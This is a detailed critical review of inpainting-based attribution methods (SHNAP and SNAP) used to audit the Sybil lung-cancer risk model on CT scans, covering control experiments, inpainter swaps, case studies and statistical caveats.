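Judging by the studies above, a detector trained on SHNAP's fills would probably find some trace of the edit. The trace matters for attribution only if it changes Sybil's score. An analyst can measure this by using the bridge on healthy lung, where there is no nodule to remove, so any change in the score must come from the edit itself.

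Sobieski and colleagues did this with gSHNAP, the version of their method for arbitrary image regions. They chose random regions inside the lungs, avoiding the nodules and the areas where Sybil's attention was highest, and used the bridge to fill them in. The regions' relative contributions clustered very close to zero. They mainly wanted to show that only a few parts of a scan influence Sybil, but the experiment also serves as a control for the generator. If any patch of generated lung could change the score, these patches should have done so. This is better evidence against a general trace effect than the reading study or the repeated runs, because it tests Sybil itself.

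The test's weakness is that it excludes the areas Sybil's attention branch attends to, so any trace left by the inpainting is less likely to affect the score. Nodules are often in high-attention areas, where the same trace could matter more. Nodule sites may also be harder to fill convincingly than random areas of lung, because they have vessels, scars or the chest wall close by.

A stricter control would use masks of the same size and shape as the nodule's, placed nearby. NLST participants had up to three yearly scans, which makes another control possible. If a nodule first appears in the second year, an analyst could inpaint the same location in the first year's scan. The anatomy around the masked area would be almost the same as in the real removal.

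#### Controls in other studies

*Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020) reports an early version of this control on mammograms. The researchers used an inpainter trained only on healthy images to replace either healthy or diseased tissue, then measured how well a classifier still separated healthy mammograms from those with masses. They repeated the healthy-tissue edit on chest X-rays with a tuberculosis classifier, but could not remove the disease because they had no outlines of it.

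The table compares their results with those of Koser and colleagues, who removed nodules from chest CT scans by replacing them with lung tissue copied from the same scan. The last two rows are for the collection in which radiologists drew the masks.

| Model | AUC, untouched | AUC, healthy tissue edited | AUC, lesion edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography classifier | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Tuberculosis classifier | 0.89 | 0.88 | Not tested |
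| NV-Reason-CT | 0.88 | Within 0.02 of untouched | 0.60 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.71 | Within 0.02 of untouched | 0.60 |

In both studies, editing healthy tissue made almost no difference, while editing the lesion had a larger effect. For mammography, though, the gap is only 0.03. The classifier may have relied on signs outside the masses, or the inpainting may not have removed all the evidence.

An unchanged AUC is also a weaker control than it appears, because AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks patients. If inpainting lowered every patient's logit by 0.2, the AUC would not change, but every SHNAP contribution would be 0.2 too high. The relevant control for attribution is the change in each scan's score.

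Koser and colleagues also made this paired comparison. For NV-Reason-CT and MedGemma 1.5, removing the nodules lowered the score more than the control edit did in 79% to 86% of cases. They also inserted artificial findings and compared each with a sham, an edit that added the same noise to the same region but no finding. The nodule shams did not consistently raise any model's score, but the collapsed-lung shams affected some models even though they added no air. One raised MedGemma 1.5's score in up to 73% of scans. Without the shams, the researchers would have concluded that the model could detect a collapsed lung.

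That example suggests why the control is worth repeating for each classifier and each kind of edit. A fill that doesn't change Sybil's score at 8 mm might change it at 30 mm, or might change another lung model's score. It would also help to report how often the control edit raises the score. Small changes that go in the same direction in nearly every scan suggest that the edit leaves a trace, even if a histogram shows them all close to zero.

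### Explaining one black box with another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to any use of generative models in explanations, because a diffusion model is as hard to inspect as the classifier it helps to explain. When an edited image changes the prediction, the cause may be the classifier's reasoning, what the generator learned about how such images look, or a flaw in the editing.

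Their alternative uses no generator. It starts with an image that the classifier classifies as healthy and finds the most similar image that it classifies as diseased. A program called ReX then identifies a minimal set of pixels in the diseased image that is enough for that classification. The method shifts a small rectangle of the healthy image towards the brightness values of those pixels, one step at a time, until the classification changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. Running it again gives the same result, because no step is random.

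Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative. The better of its two versions changed the classification of 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin images while staying within set limits on how much the picture could change. A generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model did worse within those limits. When larger changes were allowed, these two models succeeded more often on the skin images but altered much of the picture.

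The GAN results illustrate the objection. The edited images resembled each other much more closely than the originals did, so the GAN seems to have applied nearly the same transformation to every patient. An analyst studying those images would have learned more about the GAN than about the patients or the classifier.

SHNAP's design addresses this objection fairly well. The generators in that comparison learned to turn one class of image into another and could change the whole picture. SHNAP's bridge has no access to Sybil's output and no target class, and it can change only what is inside a mask that the analyst chose beforehand. The bridge's biases can still affect the result, but for nodules of ordinary size they can do so only through the appearance of at most a few cubic centimetres of tissue.

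The alternative also can't determine how much an existing nodule contributes to a score. It instead finds a small change that makes a healthy image count as diseased, and Kelly and colleagues say that the change need not look like disease. It still requires choosing a fill, because ReX covers parts of the image with a fixed value, typically 0. The same kind of crude replacement gave very unstable results for Sybil.

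The objection still applies inside the mask. The bridge determines how healthy the replacement tissue is, and a single set of attributions cannot separate the effect of that tissue from Sybil's response to the missing nodule. Copying lung tissue from elsewhere in the same scan, as Koser and colleagues did, would remove the nodule without a generator and provide an independent comparison.

### Swapping the inpainter

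If a result depends on how one particular generator edits images, it should change when another generator makes the edits. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used this check in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, a study of photographs. They removed one object at a time from 307 scenes, producing 1,306 edited images, and measured how much each removal changed the descriptions that people and 19 vision-language models gave. The models' descriptions depended more on an object's size than people's did, and less on whether the object was a person.

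Google's Nano Banana 2 made the original edits. The researchers redid all 1,306 with MAT, an older GAN-based inpainter, using the same masks, and ran all 19 models on the new images. MAT left visible flaws in some images, but the main differences between models and people remained.

They also checked for changes outside the masks, since Nano Banana 2 can alter the rest of a picture. In one scene, removing a television also removed its pink glow from the wall. These changes correlated only weakly with object size (−0.17) and could not explain why the models were so sensitive to size. This check is less necessary for SHNAP, provided it pastes back only the voxels inside the mask.

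Sobieski and colleagues did not run the first check on SHNAP, which would be to recalculate its attributions with a second inpainter. They compared their bridge with MAISIv2 and Lung-DDPM only on how well each reconstructed hidden tissue. They had already adapted both generators to fill holes in chest CT, so most of the work for this check was done. For a patient with three nodules, it would require three more fills and seven more runs of Sybil.

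MAISIv2 would be a better choice than Lung-DDPM, whose fills were so poor that disagreement would mean little. Copied lung would make a useful third version, because two generators can leave similar traces, which makes agreement between the bridge and MAISIv2 alone less conclusive. Suppose a nodule's contribution is 0.50 with the bridge, 0.44 with MAISIv2 and 0.53 with copied lung. The spread of 0.09 would be a better guide to the uncertainty than a standard deviation of 0.016 between repeated runs. If the three results were 0.50, 0.10 and 0.25, the analyst should not report a contribution for that nodule.

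Wen and colleagues tested whether their overall findings still held after the swap. That is enough to support claims about how models behave in general, but a claim about one patient's nodule requires the results to agree for that nodule. Sobieski and colleagues make both kinds of claim about Sybil, so they would have to report the comparison for each nodule.

It may also be possible to cancel a trace instead of avoiding it. In *RATE*, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied models that score text and used a language model to rewrite passages with one attribute changed. The rewriting caused other changes too, so they rewrote the result to change the attribute back, and compared the two rewrites. Both had been through the language model, so its side effects largely cancelled.

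The analyst could use the bridge to put the nodule back into the filled hole, with SNAP's technique for inserting nodules, and compare the result with the nodule-free scan. Both scans would then contain generated tissue in the same place. The effects of editing might not fully cancel, because blending in an existing nodule changes the voxels less than filling an empty hole and probably leaves a fainter trace. The analyst could measure the remaining difference with control edits in healthy lung.

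## What removal showed about Sybil

Sobieski and colleagues ran SHNAP on two collections of scans, which differ in how doctors established which nodules were malignant and in how closely the masks fit the nodules. Both differences affect how to interpret the results.

### The two datasets

The LUNA25 scans come from 2,120 people who joined NLST at 33 US centres between 2002 and 2004, according to Radboud University Medical Center. Biopsies confirmed the 555 malignant nodules, and the 5,608 benign ones stayed stable over two years of follow-up. These labels are reliable because they don't depend on how a nodule looked on one scan. Radiologists who have only the scan are much less accurate. In *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* (Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, 2026), 65 radiologists assessed nodules of 5 to 15 mm from three European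 screening trials. Their average AUC was 0.70, and the best AI system in the LUNA25 challenge reached 0.78.

Sobieski and colleagues report the LUNA25 results on a test split but don't give its size. They divided NLST in the same way as Sybil's developers, so the split presumably leaves out the scans used to train Sybil. If the split's share of LUNA25 is the same as the test set's share of NLST, it has roughly 700 scans and 100 malignant nodules.

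The other collection is their internal set of 243 scans from 145 patients, which includes more severe cases. The two radiologists who drew the masks also classified each nodule as malignant or benign. Sobieski and colleagues don't mention biopsies for this set. If the labels are based only on how the radiologists read the images, a large contribution from a "malignant" nodule shows that Sybil's output matches the radiologists' judgement, but not necessarily that either is correct.

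### How much of the risk comes from nodules

For each scan, Sobieski and colleagues calculated the RNC, the share of the predicted probability that disappears when all listed nodules are removed. In LUNA25, most benign cases had a low RNC, with a long tail of high values. The malignant cases formed two groups, one with an RNC close to zero. In the internal set, nodules accounted for more of the risk overall, and the benign cases had a larger tail of high values. The paper shows these distributions as plots and gives no percentages.

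In the group near zero, removing a confirmed cancer from the scan hardly changes Sybil's score. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil "frequently ignores known lesions in favor of background context". If they are right, this is the most worrying result in the audit, but there are other possible explanations.

The removal may have failed because the spherical LUNA25 masks missed parts of some nodules, which the bridge then redrew. In the internal set, where radiologists had drawn the masks, the nodules contributed more to Sybil's prediction. Sobieski and colleagues attribute the difference to the severity of the cases, but the masks also differed. They could separate the two effects by repeating the analysis of the internal set with spherical masks. If a group of nodules with contributions near zero then appeared among the same patients, the masks would be responsible.

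Another possible explanation is that some of the cancers did not yet look like cancer. *Designing UNICORN* (2026) describes a test set that is similar to the LUNA25 challenge's and uses the first scan on which each malignant nodule appears. If LUNA25 also includes such early scans, a small, smooth nodule could reasonably contribute little to Sybil's score. Comparing malignant and benign nodules of the same size would show whether Sybil misses signs that were visible at the time.

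Some evidence for a weak response doesn't depend on inpainting. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports a median one-year risk from Sybil of 3.1% for patients who were diagnosed with lung cancer and 1.1% for the others. Every patient had a nodule, so half of those with cancer had a predicted risk of 3.1% or less despite a visible nodule. Sybil therefore probably does respond weakly to many malignant nodules, although the size of the group near zero in LUNA25 may be exaggerated.

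The phrase "in favor of background context" also fits only some of these scans. If a cancer patient has a predicted risk of 30% and an RNC of zero, the high score comes entirely from the background. If the predicted risk is instead 1%, Sybil has missed the cancer. Total risk matters in the benign tail too, where an RNC of 80% is harmless if the total risk is 1% but could lead to an unnecessary biopsy if it is 30%.

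### Four patients

Sobieski and colleagues examine four patients' nodules in detail. They set the cut-off for a positive prediction low enough to catch at least 95% of cancers, so many false positives are expected.

An RNC is easier to interpret as a ratio. If removing the nodules cuts the probability by 60%, 40% of it remains, so the nodules had multiplied the probability by 1/0.4, or 2.5.

| Patient | Outcome | RNC | Effect of the nodules on the probability |
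|---|---|---|---|
| Five nodules, one large and dense | False positive | 60% | Multiplied by 2.5 |
| One dominant nodule with a dense centre and a hazy surround | False positive | 78% | Multiplied by 4.5 |
| Two nodules near the edge of the lung | Missed cancer | 11% | Multiplied by 1.1 |
| Malignant nodules with negative effects | Correct positive | About 0% | Almost none |

#### The large nodule

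For the patient with five nodules, nearly all of the nodules' contribution comes from a large, dense one in the upper right lung. Two smaller ones in the left lung contribute very little. Sobieski and colleagues compare this to a radiologist's caution, writing that the large nodule is suspicious while small nodules scattered across both lungs suggest an old infection.

The attributions support the first half of this comparison. They aren't evidence that Sybil connected the small nodules with infection, because a classifier that responded only to size and density would give the same result. They also don't establish that the large nodule caused the false positive. If the predicted risk was 10% and the cut-off was 3%, the risk without the nodules would be 4%, which is still positive. To find the cause, an analyst has to calculate the RNC and compare the nodule-free scan's risk with the cut-off.

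#### The nodule that lost its influence

The second patient's dominant nodule has a dense centre surrounded by ground glass. This can indicate an invasive adenocarcinoma, but pneumonia can look the same, so Sobieski and colleagues consider the high score defensible. However, on the patient's later yearly scans, most of the contribution moved to a different nodule. They call this shift dangerous instability and conclude that it makes the model untrustworthy.

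A shift like this, from one dominant nodule to another, means that Sybil's response to at least one of them changed substantially, unless a fill or a mask failed in one of the years. A small change would not be enough, because Shapley values stay close when two nodules have similar effects, even if the score depends only on the stronger one. For example, if one nodule alone adds 1.5 to the logit, the other alone adds 1.4 and both together add 1.5, the Shapley values are 0.8 and 0.7. With occlusion, a tiny change in such a case could decide which nodule appears to matter.

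If the first nodule was pneumonia and had cleared up, its contribution should have fallen, but if both nodules looked the same from year to year, Sobieski and colleagues' criticism is justified. The benign label gives their criticism some support, since LUNA25 requires two years of stability for that label. The paper doesn't provide the yearly measurements of both nodules that would settle the question, and its evidence for instability comes from one patient.

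#### The missed cancer

The third patient had cancer, but Sybil predicted a low risk. The model responded more to a nodule with spiky edges, a common sign of malignancy, than to a second nodule against the pleura, the lining of the lung. Sobieski and colleagues consider that ranking correct, but the two nodules together account for only 11% of the predicted risk.

This case depends less on the inpainting than the others because Sybil's score was already too low on the original scan. Even if the inpainting had left part of a nodule behind, Sybil would still have missed the cancer. The reason it did so is less certain. Both nodules are close to the lung's edge, and Sobieski and colleagues suggest that something in Sybil suppresses its response there. They also show a malignant nodule at the pleura that contributed almost nothing to the score on consecutive yearly scans, and they call the failure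 systematic. These examples can't separate the effect of a nodule's position from that of its appearance, because that would require moving the same nodule to different places.

Appearance alone can lead a model to miss a cancer. *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction* describes another patient with a spiky malignant nodule that Sybil and two other models scored extremely low. One of those two, by Venkadesh and colleagues, examines a small block around each nodule. A problem specific to how Sybil processes the edge of the lung would not explain that model's low score.

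#### The nodules that counted against cancer

The fourth patient had cancer and Sybil gave a high score, but each nodule on its own lowered that score. A positive interaction between the nodules cancelled this out, so together they contributed almost nothing. Sobieski and colleagues describe this as being right for the wrong reasons, because they think Sybil treats the malignant nodules as evidence against cancer and relies on the background.

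The table has invented logits that reproduce this pattern with two nodules.

| Nodules kept | Logit | Logit with a different nodule-free scan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| First only | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Second only | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the middle column, each nodule has a main effect of −0.3 and the interaction is 0.6, so the total is zero. But removing either nodule from the original scan lowers the logit from −0.5 to −0.8, which means each nodule raises the score in the scan the patient actually had. A nodule lowers the score only when the other is absent, so "evidence against cancer" describes at best half of its effect.

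The last column shows how much the result depends on the nodule-free scan. If that scan's logit were −1.1, each nodule would add 0.3, the interaction would be zero, and the result would not be unusual. Unconvincing fills could produce the difference. Because Sybil has a max-pooling branch, a slightly dense fill might have no effect beside a real nodule but raise the score when both nodules are gone. An error of 0.6 would be large, and the control edits in random parts of the lung suggest that such errors are uncommon. But if Sobieski and colleagues chose this patient because the result was strange, such an error is more likely here than in a typical scan. It would be sensible to fill both holes again, ideally with another inpainter, before drawing conclusions about Sybil.

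If the result holds up, the background did produce the high score. That isn't necessarily a fault in a model that predicts risk up to six years ahead, since emphysema, for example, is a legitimate sign of risk. But such a score would be a poor guide to where to take a biopsy.

### Looking beyond the nodules

SHNAP can't find a problem outside the nodule masks, because everything there is part of the baseline term. Sobieski and colleagues therefore also used gSHNAP, the version for arbitrary regions, which they selected by applying a threshold to Sybil's attention map. The bridge replaces each region with the most likely content given the surroundings, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for nodules. Objects such as metal clips are rare in the training scans, so the replacement usually won't include them.

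gSHNAP uses the attention map only to choose which regions to test. It measures a region's contribution by replacing the region and scoring the scan again, so an inaccurate map doesn't invalidate a measured effect, but it can cause gSHNAP to miss regions that affect the score. *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?* (Hall, 2025) reports that Lee and colleagues found Sybil's maps poor at locating tumours, particularly those not yet visible. gSHNAP could also miss an object that affects the score only through the max-pooling branch, which the maps leave out.

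Many of the high-attention regions lowered the score, and their relative contributions were negative more often than those of the nodules. A bright spot on the attention map therefore doesn't reliably show that the region raised the patient's risk score.

Sobieski and colleagues report that attention often falls on regions that affect the score and contain no nodule. They show these examples.

| Object | Patients shown | Effect on the score |
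|---|---|---|
| Two ECG electrodes on the chest | 1 | Together account for 50% of the risk |
| Metal snaps, apparently from a hospital gown | 1 | Largest contribution of five regions |
| Jaw | 1, the same patient as the snaps | Lowers the score |
| Goitre, an enlarged thyroid gland | 1 | A main source of the risk |
| Metal object behind the back | 1 | A large contribution |

Sybil's response to electrodes is its clearest failure. Removing two electrodes on the skin from the scan of a patient without cancer halved the predicted risk, a change with no clinical justification. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that doctors used the electrodes to synchronise the scan with the heartbeat, and that Sybil learned to associate them with critical illness. They conclude that such correlations make deployment unacceptable.

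The experiment doesn't test this account of what Sybil learned. Sybil may instead respond to a small, dense, round object as it would to a nodule, wherever the object is. Blanking out everything beyond the skin would help in either case, but if Sybil mistakes dense objects for nodules, a surgical clip inside the chest could have the same effect as an electrode. To distinguish the two explanations, an analyst could compare cancer rates in training scans with and without electrodes, then insert electrodes and plain metal discs into other patients' scans.

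Their explanation for the jaw's negative contribution is more speculative. They suggest that Sybil treats the jaw as a large, solitary mass resembling a benign nodule. But a negative contribution means only that the score rose when generated content replaced the jaw, and that content could itself have caused the rise. The bridge learned from randomly placed cubes of chest scans, few of which can have included a jaw, so its fill may be unrealistic. The random-region control doesn't rule this out for the jaw or the electrodes, because all of its regions were inside the lungs.

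Sobieski and colleagues do not say how often any of these objects affects Sybil. They searched both datasets and show one patient for each object, so the electrode problem could occur in one scan in several thousand or in one in fifty. That difference matters greatly to a hospital deciding whether to use Sybil. One convincing case proves that the failure can happen, but estimating how often it does would require counting the scans with electrodes and reporting the change in score for all of them.

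#### Cutting away the neck and abdomen

In *Virtual-Eyes*, Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior (2025) tested how much Sybil depends on surroundings, without using a generator. Their program keeps the block of slices containing the lungs and discards those above and below. On 153 NLST patients, 36 of them with cancer, this lowered Sybil's AUC from 0.886 to 0.837. Sybil detected 20 of the cancers (56%) instead of 26 (72%), while false alarms fell from 16 to 11.

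Hoq and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that Sybil relies partly on context or shortcuts. Sybil may also have done worse because its developers trained it on untrimmed scans, so a volume that stops at the edge of the lungs is unlike its training data. Covering a nodule with a grey patch has the same weakness, and gSHNAP is better in this respect because it keeps the scan complete. Trimming would usually remove the jaw, so the test is relevant there, but it gives little evidence about electrodes or gown snaps, because those next to the lungs remain in the slices that the program keeps.

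### The background and the patient's age

In a preliminary analysis, Sobieski and colleagues tested whether the baseline term rises with age. They used mixed-effects regression, which can account for several scans from the same patient. The baseline term rose with age in both datasets, with p-values of 0.05 in LUNA25 and 0.027 in the internal set. A p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if there were no real association.

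Neither result is strong alone, but both point in the same direction. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, gives a joint p-value of about 0.01. The association is probably real, provided age wasn't one of many variables tested.

The p-values don't measure the size of the effect, and the paper gives no slope. LUNA25 also has a narrow age range, which makes a trend harder to detect. *NodMAISI* (2025), which used most of the collection, reports a mean age of 63.3 years and a standard deviation of 5.3. If the logit rose by 0.03 per year of age, the logits of two patients one standard deviation apart would differ by only 0.16, about half of what a modest nodule might add.

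Sobieski and colleagues think Sybil probably estimates age from features such as bone density. This is plausible, since its developers had found that it could recover a person's sex and smoking status from a scan. But older participants have often smoked for longer and have more emphysema, which could raise the baseline even if Sybil doesn't estimate age. Unlisted nodules also count towards the baseline and may be more common in older people. Adjusting the regression for smoking history and emphysema would show how much of the age trend remains. Changing the density of the vertebrae in a nodule-free scan would test whether bone density itself affects Sybil's score.

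## Inserting a nodule from another patient

SNAP (Substitutive Nodule Attribution Probing) puts the same nodule in many places and records how much the score changes in each. It can therefore help show whether Sybil missed the cancers near the pleura because of their position or appearance.

### Reinsertion and transplantation

SHNAP puts a patient's own nodules back in their original places, unaltered. SNAP transplants a nodule from one patient into another patient's lung, where the generator has to alter the nodule to make it fit.

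Reinsertion measures how much of a patient's score comes from a nodule the patient already has, which is what a doctor looking at that patient's scan needs to know. Transplantation measures how much a given nodule would add if it were in a given place in a given lung, which is more useful to a developer looking for places where the model misses cancers.

The SNAP score is a single subtraction:

ψ = logit with the nodule inserted − logit of the untouched scan

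A ψ of 1 multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by about 2.7. Inserting a nodule with a ψ of 2 into a scan with a predicted risk of 2% raises that risk to 13%. Shapley values aren't needed here because the inserted nodule is the only change.

The baseline is the second patient's untouched scan, including any nodules already in it. Because Sybil has a max-pooling branch, a transplanted nodule may add little to the predicted risk if the scan already contains a more suspicious one. A low ψ can therefore reflect the patient's other nodules as well as the position of the transplanted one.

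### Algorithm 2 step by step

The procedure needs a target scan, the voxels of the source nodule, the nodule's mask and a target coordinate.

1. The program moves the nodule and its mask to the target coordinate.
2. It pastes the nodule into the scan, which leaves a visible seam.
3. It runs the diffusion bridge's forward process up to a time τ, so that noise partly covers the pasted nodule.
4. It runs the bridge backwards from τ to 0, which removes the noise and redraws the nodule to suit its new surroundings.
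5. Sybil scores the result, and the program subtracts the logit of the untouched scan.

The pseudocode for the third step leaves out the mask, although the corresponding line for removal includes it. This is probably a mistake, since the bridge needs a mask that marks which voxels to change, and the first step has just moved one into place.

Insertion uses the bridge in the same way as removal, except that the forward process stops at τ = 0.3 instead of continuing to t = 1, when nothing is left in the hole. In the earlier four-voxel example, pasting a nodule into the healthy row gives (−0.7, 0.2, 0.4, −0.6). At t = 0.3, α is 0.7, and with the same noise as before the row becomes (−0.7, 0.25, 0.23, −0.6). The two middle voxels have lost their detail but are still much denser than lung, so the network's estimate will include something dense there.

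### The blending theorem

Sobieski and colleagues justify the partial noise with the theorem by Verdú that they also use for removal. It concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. To calculate D, one draws a sample from the first distribution, takes the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the first than under the second, and averages over many samples. D is zero only if the distributions are identical. When the same noise process acts on both,

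D(pₜ¹ ‖ pₜ²) = D(p₀¹ ‖ p₀²) − ½ ∫₀ᵗ J(u) du

Here p₀¹ and p₀² are the two distributions at the start, and pₜ¹ and pₜ² are the same distributions at time t. J is the relative Fisher information, the average squared difference between the gradients of the two log-densities, weighted by how fast the process is adding noise. A squared difference cannot be negative, so D cannot increase.

For insertion, the first distribution is ordinary scans and the second is scans with a transplanted nodule that fits its surroundings. The formula shows that D falls, but not how fast, and it gives no threshold below which the network would be unable to distinguish the two. The theorem therefore does not guarantee, as Sobieski and colleagues say it does, that at τ the network will treat the noisy scan as a valid sample from the first distribution.

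For example, suppose a single voxel's value is normally distributed, with a mean of −0.7 in healthy lung and 0.2 in a nodule, and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. The table gives D as the bridge's forward process runs at a constant rate, for two values of the total noise variance.

| Time t | D, total variance 0.04 | D, total variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 0.3 | 14.9 | 0.9 |
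| 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.04 |

The theorem holds in both columns, but at t = 0.3 a typical sample is about three million times more likely under its own distribution in the first column and only 2.5 times more likely in the second. Choosing τ requires knowing the noise schedule and deciding how small D has to be.

Using indistinguishability to justify insertion is also in tension with the nodule's survival, which depends on the two distributions still differing at τ. If they were the same, the noisy scan would carry no sign of the pasted nodule, and a perfect reverse process would produce ordinary scans, in which a nodule at that spot is rare.

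For insertion, τ has to fall in the range where noise hides the seam but leaves the nodule obvious. In the one-voxel example, D is proportional to the squared difference between the two averages, so it is 324 times smaller for a mismatch of 0.05 at the seam than for the difference of 0.9 between nodule and lung. At t = 0.3 in the first column, D is 0.05 for the seam and 14.9 for the nodule.

### How the radiologists' ratings set τ

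To choose τ, Sobieski and colleagues had the two radiologists from the removal study compare 110 pairs of scans. Each pair showed an original nodule and its transplanted version, made with τ set between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The radiologists judged whether the transplanted nodule differed noticeably in its structure, its signs of malignancy or how it fitted the background. Low settings left artifacts from the pasting, and high settings changed the nodule too much. The team found the best balance at 0.3 and used it for every later experiment.

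If the pairs were spread evenly, each setting had ten. Even a perfect score on ten pairs has a 95% confidence interval that reaches down to 69%, or 83% if both radiologists rated every pair and their answers were independent. That is enough data to rule out the extreme settings, but hardly enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.2 or 0.4.

One value may also not suit every nodule. A solid nodule's contrast with healthy lung is nearly six times that of the faintest ground glass. If D again grows with the square of the contrast, the solid nodule's D starts about 32 times larger, so noise that leaves the solid nodule intact could erase much of the ground glass. The bridge might then replace the ground glass with healthy tissue, and the resulting low ψ would look like a failure by Sybil.

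Repeating a sample of insertions at 0.2 and 0.4 would show how much the results depend on the setting. An analyst could also remove a nodule, use SNAP to transplant it back in the same place, and compare the score with that of the original scan. Any difference would measure what the blending does to the nodule, because the patient and position stay the same.

### One patient, then twelve

The first experiment inserted a single malignant nodule at more than 5,000 sites in one patient's lungs. Sybil's response mostly changed smoothly from site to site. Sobieski and colleagues point out one site at the base of the lung with a strong response, one near the pleura with a weaker response, and one where the nodule had no apparent effect. They suggest that Sybil failed to distinguish the nodule from the surrounding tissue at the last site. The bridge may instead have blurred the nodule into that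 tissue while inserting it. Inspecting the edited scan should show which explanation is correct.

The second experiment combined 20 nodules, ten malignant and ten benign, with 12 patients' scans. Each of the 240 combinations had about 900 insertions, for a total of roughly 200,000. In five-litre lungs, 900 evenly spread sites would be about 1.8 cm apart, and the 5,000 sites of the first experiment about 1 cm apart. A separate segmentation model marked the lungs and their lobes to keep the insertions inside the lung. Each insertion took 100 evaluations of the bridge, or some 20 million in total, so SNAP needs much more computation than SHNAP on the same number of scans.

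#### The upper lobes

The right lung has an upper, middle and lower lobe, while the left has only an upper and a lower. Averaged over the combinations, ψ was higher in both upper lobes than in the middle and lower lobes (p ≤ 0.009 for each comparison, corrected for multiple comparisons). ψ in the right middle lobe did not differ from ψ in the lower lobes, and Sybil responded about equally to nodules on the left and right sides.

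This matches what doctors know about lung cancer. Two established risk calculators, the Mayo model from 1997 and the PanCan model from 2013, count an upper-lobe position as a sign of malignancy. Sybil was given no explicit information about lobes, so it presumably learned the association from its training scans. The match is only in the direction of the effect. Both calculators are logistic regressions, so they express the effect of an upper-lobe position in logits, and one could compare its size directly with SNAP's difference between lobes.

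Alternatively, nodules may be easier to detect in the upper lobes, for example because fewer large vessels surround them. This could explain the difference between lobes even if Sybil had not learned where cancers occur. If so, the difference should shrink when the comparison includes only sites with similar surrounding tissue.

#### The same nodule in different patients

Average ψ also differed between patients (p < 0.001), which means that the same 20 nodules added more to the score in some patients than in others. Sobieski and colleagues take the difference to mean that some patients naturally trigger higher risks. But ψ is calculated by subtracting each patient's own logit, so a high background risk does not raise it.

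That is evidence against their earlier conclusion that Sybil processes nodules independently of the background, an independence SHNAP could not test. The contributions within one scan may still add up, but a nodule's contribution in one patient does not carry over to another. They also argue that the additive fit makes SNAP's results more reliable. The fit gives SNAP only limited support, because fitting the nodules a patient already has does not show how Sybil responds to a new one somewhere else.

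#### Twelve scans or 200,000 samples?

Insertions in the same scan are not independent, because they share the same anatomy and neighbouring ones share much of the same tissue. If one patient has unusually clear upper lobes, all the insertions there will have a high ψ, and counting each as separate evidence would make the p-values far too small.

For the lobes, the problem is probably smaller than the total suggests. Sobieski and colleagues first averaged the scores by lobe, which would leave 1,200 values, one for each lobe in each combination, but these still come from only 12 patients. A simple test would count the patients whose upper lobes score higher than their other lobes. The two-sided p-value would be about 0.0005 if this were true of all 12 patients, 0.04 for 10 and 0.15 for nine.

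The p-values have a second problem that works in the opposite direction. The analysis of variance that produced them included patient and lobe as factors but not nodule, so it counted the large differences between nodules as random noise. These differences cancel out in comparisons between lobes because the same 20 nodules went into every lobe of every patient. The analysis therefore overestimated the noise in these comparisons, and the upper-lobe effect may be clearer than its p-value suggests.

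The same omission also weakens the conclusion that the lobe pattern is a global property of Sybil. Sobieski and colleagues infer this because the analysis found no sign that the pattern varied from patient to patient (p ≈ 1.0). When the noise estimate is too large, however, one would expect a p-value close to 1 even if the pattern did vary moderately. Adding the nodule as a third factor would give a fairer test.

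### Weaker responses near the lung's edge

Sobieski and colleagues next fitted a line that predicts ψ from the distance to the pleura. The response was weaker closer to the pleura (p < 0.001), but distance alone explained only 7.1% of the variance. Letting the relationship differ between nodules raised this to 45.5%. They report that influence fell near the pleura for malignant nodules but not for benign ones, and call this a radial sensitivity bias.

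The rise from 7.1% to 45.5% overstates how much distance to the edge matters. Some nodules add more to the score than others wherever they are, and a model that includes nodule identity can explain those differences without using distance. If one nodule always added 3 and another always added 0.5, identity would explain all of the variance and distance none. There is no comparison with a model that uses identity alone. If that model explained 40% of the variance, distance would add only 5.5 percentage points.

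The influence of benign nodules may also change little because it is small to begin with. If the response to every nodule halved near the pleura, a malignant nodule's influence might drop from 2 to 1 and a benign one's from 0.2 to 0.1. The malignant nodule's drop would be ten times larger in logits, although both fell by the same proportion. On the other hand, a straight line may understate the effect, because the curves for individual nodules are not straight and a line would fit a sharp drop in the last centimetre poorly.

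If the regression used every insertion, non-independence matters more here than for the lobes. A correlation this weak needs about 150 independent observations to reach p < 0.001. It would have p ≈ 0.00003 if all 240 combinations were independent, but p ≈ 0.4 if each of the 12 scans counted as only one observation. The correct p-value is somewhere in between, because each scan contains many distances to compare. Fitting a separate slope for each scan and checking whether the 12 slopes agree would avoid the problem. I don't expect the trend to vanish, but its p-value is not a good guide to how reliably it would appear in other patients.

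### Is zero-padding the cause?

A convolution calculates each new value from a voxel and its neighbours. At the border of the scan, some neighbours are missing, and most networks use zeros in their place (zero-padding). Sobieski and colleagues suggest that this weakens Sybil's response near the edge, but they have not tested it.

The idea builds on work by Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), who investigated in *Mind the Pad* why a traffic-light detector missed a clearly visible light. The detector scored the light only 7%, but found it once they shifted the image up or down. They then placed one traffic light at many positions and mapped the scores, much as SNAP does with a nodule, and found a band where detection failed. When they replaced the zero padding with mirrored values from inside the image, the detector found lights in that band too. Retraining it with mirrored padding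 raised its average precision from 49.6% to 57% under a common criterion for matching boxes.

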